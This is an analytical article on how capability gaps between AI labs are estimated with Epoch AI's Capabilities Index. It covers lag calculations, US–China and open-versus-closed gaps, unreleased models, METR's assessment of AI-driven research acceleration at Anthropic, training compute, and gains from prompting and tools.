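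The method gives each model a single capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and Claude 2 has 1.40. How far apart they score depends on the test:

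| Benchmark | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 0, slope 1 | 83% | 80% |
| Difficulty 1.5, slope 5 | 62% | 38% |
| Difficulty 3, slope 5 | 0.09% | 0.03% |

The first row has the values the team assigned to WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, and the other two rows are made up. The gap in capability is the same in all three rows, but it would be obvious only on the second test.

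Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a program estimates them all together. It starts with the same values for every model and every benchmark, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. If several models score 90% on an old benchmark and 10% on a new one, the new one must be harder. Because those models were tested on both, the program can also compare a model tested only on the old benchmark with a model tested only on the new one.

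Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. They estimated 253 numbers from these scores, with only about five scores for each number.

### An arbitrary zero

The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions. Multiplying them all by ten and dividing the slopes by ten doesn't either. Someone therefore has to choose the scale's zero point and unit. In the paper, WinoGrande's difficulty is 0 and its slope is 1. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

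Those choices set the scale, much as the freezing and boiling points of water set the Celsius scale. Percentage differences between scores are meaningless, as they are for Chatbot Arena's ratings, so a model at 150 is not 25% more capable than one at 120.

One way to make the points more concrete is to see what models at different levels can do. Epoch AI published scores on FrontierMath and on a mock version of the AIME, the contest that strong students take after the AMC:

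| Model | ECI | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 120 | 3% | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 7% | 1% |
| o1-mini | 137 | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 91% | 27% |

Claude 2 did slightly better than GPT-4 on the mock contest, but both scores are so close to zero that they hardly help to rank the two. GPT-4's higher place in the index comes from other tests.

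When the index came out, five points also corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, a 6.7-point gap would mean tasks about two and a half times as long.

### How long rivals took to match GPT-4

In Epoch AI's table of September 1, 2026, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and Claude 2 scores 119.5. These are the scores and dates for OpenAI's three main rivals:

| Lab | Model from 2023 | First model in the table to pass GPT-4 | Time after GPT-4 |
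|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2: 119.5 | Claude 3 Opus: 126.5 | 11.5 months |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 116.9 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024): 127.2 | 14 months |
| xAI | none | Grok-2 (December 2024): 130.8 | 21 months |

There are two obvious ways to calculate Anthropic's lag. One is to divide the gap in points by the speed at which the best models were improving. Before reasoning models, the top score rose by about 6 points a year, so

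lag = 6.7 / 6 = 1.1 years, or about 13 months.

The other way is to count how long Anthropic took to match GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and the table dates Claude 3 Opus to February 29, 2024. Anthropic released Opus to the public a few days later, but the gap is under 12 months with either date.

The first calculation assumes steady progress, but no model in the table beat GPT-4 for almost a year. The figure of 6 points a year comes from a line fitted to the leading models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. GPT-4 was about three points above that line, which did not reach GPT-4's score until September 2023.

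The lag depends on which trend line is used. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put the pace before April 2024 at about 8 points a year, partly because that analysis included models from before 2023. At that pace, Anthropic's lag would be 10 months. The scores have also changed as Epoch AI has added tests. In the 2025 paper, the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 2 was 0.20 units and progress before spring 2024 was about 0.35 units a year, which makes the lag 7 months.

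The lag also depends on the day it is measured. When Claude 2 came out in July 2023, GPT-4 had been available for only four months, and no earlier model in the table was as good as Claude 2. The lag that day, counted from when the best model was last no better than Claude 2, was therefore four months. It then grew by a day every day until Claude 3 Opus arrived.

| Calculation | Anthropic's lag |
|---|---|
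| 6.7 points at 6 points a year | 13 months |
| Time from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus | 11.5 months |
| 6.7 points at 8 points a year | 10 months |
| Gap and pace in the 2025 paper | 7 months |
| Looking back from Claude 2's release | 4 months |

The 11.5-month wait is the best single answer to how long GPT-4 stayed ahead of Anthropic, because it relies on events and needs no estimate of the average pace. But nobody could have known it in 2023, when people could only look back or guess how fast Anthropic would improve.

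### How certain are the scores?

The 90% intervals for GPT-4's score (120.8 to 130.1) and Claude 2's (113.4 to 123.8) overlap, but that doesn't mean the models were equally good. If the errors in the two scores are independent, GPT-4's lead was probably between zero and 14 points. At 6 points a year, that puts Claude 2 anywhere from zero to more than two years behind. The uncertainty is probably smaller than this, because some errors come from the tests and affect both models.

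Two versions of GPT-4 differ by nearly as much. The June 2023 version scores 121.9, about four points below the March version. Taken literally, that gap means OpenAI's update set GPT-4 back by more than eight months of progress. Voters on Chatbot Arena also preferred the March version, but the two scored almost the same on some tests, with 92% and 90% on GSM8K and 1% each on the mock AIME.

Claude 2 was only 2.4 points behind the June version, or about five months. The choice of version matters much less for the waiting time, because no other company's model in the table beat even the June version before Claude 3 Opus did.

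A small error in the other direction would change the lag, however, because Claude 3 Opus passed the March version by only 0.3 points. If GPT-4's score had been half a point higher, Anthropic would not have caught up until Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a lag of 15 months.

The comparisons with Google and xAI are weaker because the table is missing important models. It omits Gemini Ultra, the strongest Gemini 1.0 model, so the score of 116.9 for Gemini 1.0 Pro makes Google look further behind than it was. It also omits the first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024. If that version was already as good as GPT-4, Google caught up at about the same time as Anthropic.

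Grok-1 is missing too, and Grok-2 appears only in its December 2024 version, although xAI first released the model in August, so the wait for xAI could have been 17 months or less. Epoch AI only scores models that have results on at least four benchmarks, which may explain some of these absences.

### Why the same gap now means fewer months

After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, the top score began to rise by about 14 points a year. The lag in months is 12 times the gap in points divided by the points gained per year, so a faster pace shrinks it:

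| Gap | At 6 points a year | At 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 6 months | 2.6 months |
| 6.7 points | 13 months | 6 months |
| 14 points | 28 months | 12 months |

Anthropic's history is a rough test of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the index with 130.0 until September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, which scored 136.6. That put Anthropic 6.6 points behind, almost exactly as far as Claude 2 had been behind GPT-4. This time Anthropic took five and a half months to reach o1-mini's level, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a little over four months.

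This may be partly because copying a new method is faster than finding one, especially after DeepSeek openly described its own version.

The table can also be used to convert months into points. A six-month lead equaled about three points before reasoning models and equals about seven now. Two labs can therefore be fewer months apart than they were in 2023 even though their models differ more in ability. The difference in ability matters to a company choosing a model, while the number of months matters more to a government asking how soon others will have a dangerous capability.

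### GPT-4's year, and the 17 changes since

GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, and the next longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven weeks* reported in July 2026 that the lead had changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it from GPT-4, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

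The September table contains 17 new leaders after GPT-4, counting Claude 3 Opus. In eight of those cases one OpenAI model replaced another, so the lead passed between companies only nine times. OpenAI had the top model for roughly three quarters of the time between Claude 3 Opus's release and September 1, 2026, including a seven-month stretch in 2025 and a six-month stretch ending in June 2026. No model stays on top for long, but OpenAI has led for much longer than seven weeks at a time.

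Some of the changes of leader may not be real, because the median new leader beat the previous one by two points and the 90% intervals usually extend at least that far on either side. Claude Fable 5, the leader on September 1, was only 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro.

The number of changes in the lead also depends on how often companies release models. A lab that splits one large improvement into three releases can produce three new leaders instead of one. GPT-4's year in the lead therefore reflects both how good it was and how rarely companies released models at the time.

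### The United States and China

Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

For each day, that analysis takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap is the time since that date, so it grows by a day every day until a strong Chinese model comes out, when it falls suddenly.

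The maximum gap of 14 months occurred in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. The September 2026 table lists only one Chinese model from that month, DeepSeek-V2. Its score of 124.6 is now 1.6 points below GPT-4's, so it no longer counts as a match. On the newer scores, the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 was Alibaba's Qwen2-72B in June, and the maximum gap was almost 15 months.

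In the more recent September table, the best Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, with a score of 157.3. American models had clearly passed that score on March 5, with GPT-5.4 Pro. By the same method, the gap was a little over four months when Kimi K3 came out and nearly six by September 1, which is close to the earlier average.

### Open-weight and closed models

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed, so the gap between Chinese and American models is closely related to the gap between open and closed ones. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average from January to late May 2026. The average from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

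The two analyses cover different periods and use different rules for catching up, so their figures don't show that open-weight models are three months closer to the frontier than Chinese ones. To allow for uncertainty, the open-weight analysis redraws the benchmark scores at random many times and refits the index each time. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model ranks higher in at least 5% of these repeats.

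That standard is generous. By the rough calculation above, even Claude 2 on its release day would nearly count as GPT-4's equal. Oddly, the rule also produces a shorter lag when scores are less certain. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the gap grew from four months to six.

The gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months. Four months is therefore at the low end of the reasonable estimates, even if the scores are fair.

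They may not be. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than their scores on public ones would suggest. A likely reason is that their developers tune them more aggressively for the public benchmarks. If so, the public scores in the index flatter open-weight models, and the real gap is longer than four months. (The index also leaves out the closed models that companies have not released.)

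Ho and colleagues looked for this kind of tuning across all models. They fitted the index once with benchmarks that big developers report in their announcements and once with benchmarks they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The test doesn't settle the question for open-weight models, because it averaged them with closed ones.

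### Can a benchmark scale show how much better a model is?

Dividing a lead in points by the points gained per year makes sense only if a point represents the same difference in capability everywhere on the scale. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, objects that people do arithmetic on benchmark scores even though most of them lack natural units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which is always the same amount of warming. On this view, a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

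Epoch AI disagrees, at least in theory. It describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

The objection is stronger here, because the spacing between models depends partly on the curve the researchers chose. Suppose three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark. On the S-shaped curve, the two gaps in capability between them are equal. If capability instead rises in a straight line with the score, the first gap is about one and a half times the second, at 23 percentage points compared with 15.

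Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well as the S-shaped curve, so the scores alone can't show which spacing is right. When they dropped benchmarks at random, the overall pace of progress hardly changed. This suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the choice of tests, but the scale's units could still be uneven.

People's impressions don't settle the question either. By the paper's estimates, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was more than one and a half times as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel smaller, or that the estimate for GPT-3 is poor because few scores exist for it. Both explanations are plausible, but the scale may also overstate recent progress relative to earlier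 progress.

However, the objection barely affects leads measured by dates. If every score in the table were squared, or changed in any other way that kept the models in the same order, Claude 3 Opus would still have passed GPT-4 on the same day, Anthropic's wait would still be 11.5 months, and GPT-4 would still have led for about a year. Only the calculations that use points would change, such as the 13-month estimate and the increase from 6 points a year to 14. The one-point tolerance in the comparison with China would also have to change.

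Anthropic's second catch-up was also faster than its first in calendar time, taking 5.5 months rather than 11.5. This is some evidence that rivals now catch up sooner, whatever the right units for measuring a lead are, but it comes from only two cases at one company.

Dates still depend on how the models rank, which depends on the skills the benchmarks cover. Anthropic's models tend to do better on coding tests than their overall scores predict and worse on tests with images, while some of Google's do the opposite. An index with more coding tests would shorten Anthropic's lag or lengthen its lead. In one version of the index, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 133.6, but Llama got 21% on the mock AIME and Claude got 9%.

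## What do public comparisons leave out?

Even a new ranking of released models can be months behind what labs have internally. In April 2026, Anthropic's best public model was about four months behind its best internal one. Rankings also seldom show how much computing power went into a model, or how much better it would do with good tools and a large budget.

### Models that labs have not released

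OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" mentions launch preparations as early as August 2022, about seven months before the release. During those months, Microsoft's researchers and outside safety testers used early versions of the model, but it did not appear on any leaderboard.

The 11.5 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are therefore the time between two releases. The time between the two labs having the capability is

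capability gap = release gap + leader's delay − follower's delay.

The delay between Anthropic finishing Claude 3 Opus and releasing it is unknown, but it was at most about seven months. Anthropic trained Claude 3 on web pages from as late as August 2023, according to Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models*. The capability gap was therefore between 12 and 19 months.

Even that range is a simplification, because a lab keeps changing a model while preparing it for release. In August 2022, OpenAI had not finished GPT-4's feedback training, though that training did not raise the model's average score on multiple-choice exams.

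Labs sometimes announce results long before they release the model. Epoch AI dates o3's announcement to December 20, 2024 and its release to April 16, 2025, so a rival's lag behind o3 is almost four months longer if measured from the announcement instead of the release.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of its skill at hacking. It released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public the same month. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 above it. The trend rose by 13.6 points a year, so the 4.8-point gap between the two models equals about four months of progress.

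This was enough to change the order of the labs. Epoch AI scored Opus 4.7 at 156.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released a week later, at 159.4. If a point means about the same on both indexes, Mythos Preview would have scored about 161. Anthropic took the public lead only in June, with Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. OpenAI may also have had a model stronger than GPT-5.5 Pro in April, so nobody outside the two companies can say which was ahead.

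### What METR found inside Anthropic

The closest outside look at a lab's unreleased work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

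In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR as calling its access to Anthropic's information "unprecedented". This access included scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Much of what METR knew about those models came from data that Anthropic supplied.

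METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

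Overall, METR judged that progress had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. This judgment covers well-specified tasks of the kind a computer can grade, and may not apply to messier work.

According to Mowshowitz, recent unreleased models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He writes that with only the public models, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was the same before and after it.

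METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, which had made progress about 1.9 times as fast as before. If so, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, because 20% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

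Readers can't check most of this, which is the study's weakness. Anthropic had the right to redact anything nonpublic, and it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version, notes that the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI are also missing.

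Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR about the rest. METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders could have judged these for themselves if everything had been published, though that might not have settled the matter.

An earlier Anthropic statement shows why access matters. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public statement was consistent with the estimate, but most readers would have imagined a much lower number.

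Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

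The study compares Anthropic with its own past, so it can't show whether Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI or Google. But it suggests that public rankings now miss more than they used to. At 14 index points a year, holding a model back for three months leaves 3.5 points of progress out of the rankings. At twice that pace, the same delay leaves out seven points, about the gap between Claude 2 and GPT-4.

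### Does computing power predict rank?

One way to guess at what labs have is to look at their resources. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. If a lab discloses a model's size and data, they can use a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI disclosed neither number for GPT-4, so Epoch AI estimated its training compute from the hardware and the length of training. For example, 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each capable of 312 trillion FLOP a second, would perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if they ran for 95 days at a third of their top speed.

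These are the estimates for the four best-known chatbots of 2023, next to their MMLU scores with five worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 83.7% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (90% interval 0.8–4.4 × 10²⁵) | 86.4% |
| Claude 2 | probably below 10²⁵ | 75.0% or 78.5% |
| Grok-1 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ (no interval given) | 73.0% |

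The entry for Claude 2 is inferred from its absence among the 33 models that Epoch AI found were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The search could have missed it, and Epoch AI thought a further 22 models were below that threshold but could not rule out that they were above it.

Compute usefully separates the top two models from the bottom two. Grok-1 had about a seventh of GPT-4's compute, so it would have been surprising if xAI had matched GPT-4. But compute puts Gemini Ultra well above GPT-4, even though GPT-4 scored higher on MMLU in this setting. Grok-1 also beat Claude 2 on the Hungarian mathematics exam.

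Four models are too few to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores, and one of the compute estimates is partly circular, because Epoch AI based its figure for Gemini Ultra on the model's benchmark scores as well as on hardware details. It estimated compute for Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o from scores alone, by fitting a curve to models whose compute it knew. This method relies on the assumption that compute predicts scores, so the estimates can't be used as evidence for it. When Epoch AI tried the method on models with known compute, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is about the difference in estimated compute between GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

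Later models show much more clearly how the link can break:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the compute. Grok 4 apparently used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored slightly higher. The index can't reliably separate those two models, but Grok 4 should have scored clearly higher if compute were all that mattered.

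Better algorithms explain part of this. Aschenbrenner estimated that they add half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year. At that rate, each operation would have become about 26 times as effective over the 34 months between GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5, and Kimi K2.5's compute would be equivalent to about seven times GPT-4's using 2023 methods.

Training data matters too. Google researchers took a language model with 8 billion parameters and trained it further on carefully cleaned scientific papers, after which it did better on hard mathematics problems than the 540-billion-parameter version without that training.

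A lab can also benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. Microsoft's Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, learned from detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests. An estimate of Orca's compute leaves out the compute that went into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Later training and longer reasoning can also raise a model's scores, as they did for o1.

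### What prompting and tools are worth

The examples of the scientific papers and Orca come from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, who wanted to compare very different improvements on one scale. They proposed the "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a lab would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit:

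1. Take a model trained with compute *C* and measure its score.
2. Add the improvement, such as a tool or a better prompt, and measure the score again.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model would need to reach the new score without the improvement.
4. The gain is *C*′/*C*.

If a model with a web browser does as well as a model trained with five times the compute and no browser, the browser's gain is 5.

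| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts and mathematics | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| An agent that searches through possible programs | over 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 times |
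| Writing 100 solutions and choosing the best with a second model | over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on human feedback | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and their one-time cost was usually under 1% of the cost of the original training. In the third row, GPT-3.5 with the search agent beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt, although GPT-4 probably took ten times as much compute to train. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on which one has better software built around it. An outsider with a small budget could build that software, even though few companies could afford to train GPT-4.

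These numbers are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from other people's published results, so many of the gains are only lower limits. A gain on one test may also do little for other tasks, whereas more training compute tends to help with almost everything. One of their formulas implied a gain of 1.2 million for cleaner data and voting on a set of hard mathematics problems. They considered some of these figures implausible.

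### Ahead on a budget, behind at its best

The running costs in the last column matter because models may rank differently at equal cost than at their best. In the school mathematics example, a model with 6 billion parameters that wrote and checked 100 solutions beat one with 175 billion parameters that answered once. If cost is proportional to the number of parameters, the larger model costs about 29 times as much per token. But the smaller model did 200 times the work of answering once, so each of its final answers cost about seven times as much as the larger model's. For the same money, it could have written and checked only 14 solutions, and it might have lost.

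The opposite can also happen. Suppose a cheap model costs one cent per attempt at a programming problem and an expensive one costs ten. The cheap model can never solve 30% of the problems and has a 30% chance per attempt of solving each of the others. The expensive model can never solve 10% and has a 60% chance per attempt on the rest. A program checks each attempt, so one success is enough.

| Budget per problem | Cheap model | Expensive model |
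|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 68% | 54% |
| 20 cents | 70% | 76% |
| $1 | 70% | 90% |

At ten cents, the cheap model gets ten attempts and is well ahead. At a dollar it is 20 points behind, because more attempts don't help with problems it can't solve at all. A company with millions of routine problems should probably buy the cheap model. Someone who wants to know whether any model can do a dangerous task should look at the bottom row.

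Single scores usually hide how much a model's performance depends on the amount spent running it. Epoch AI's index combines a model's reasoning settings, so its table gives GPT-5.5 the same score at the lowest setting as at the highest, which costs more to run. Labs can also spend far more on their own problems than customers do. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, put the difference at roughly 10,000 times. He gave no calculation, but even a much smaller difference could let a lab do things with a model that no public test has shown.

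### Who can see behind the ranking?

A lab's staff know most about its unreleased models, though they usually know much less about a rival's. Their impressions can be unreliable. When Anthropic's employees reported that Mythos had made them four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speedup very unlikely. Such a speedup would help the company as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed. But doubters have been wrong too. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's estimate is well above that.

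Outside evaluators have less reason to flatter the company, and their access has grown. Anthropic shared some results of its internal monitoring in a supplementary document for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered a February 2026 report. By October, six METR employees had desks, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. It also says that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Compute and training information are among the facts that a comparison of labs would need most.

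METR took no payment for its study but still depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed their work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. Even an evaluator that had studied several labs could not publish a ranking of their unreleased models if each lab could redact its own part.

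Some governments test models, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos 5, but such tests reveal little about how fast a lab is improving or what it will have next. Governments also have powers that evaluators lack, such as securities law, which can lead labs to disclose a little more. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already met it.

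Legislators could demand the same internal data from every leading lab, which would allow a direct comparison. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. But the data would age quickly. If Anthropic's models now improve by about 27 index points a year, documents that take six months to arrive would describe models about 13 points behind its latest.
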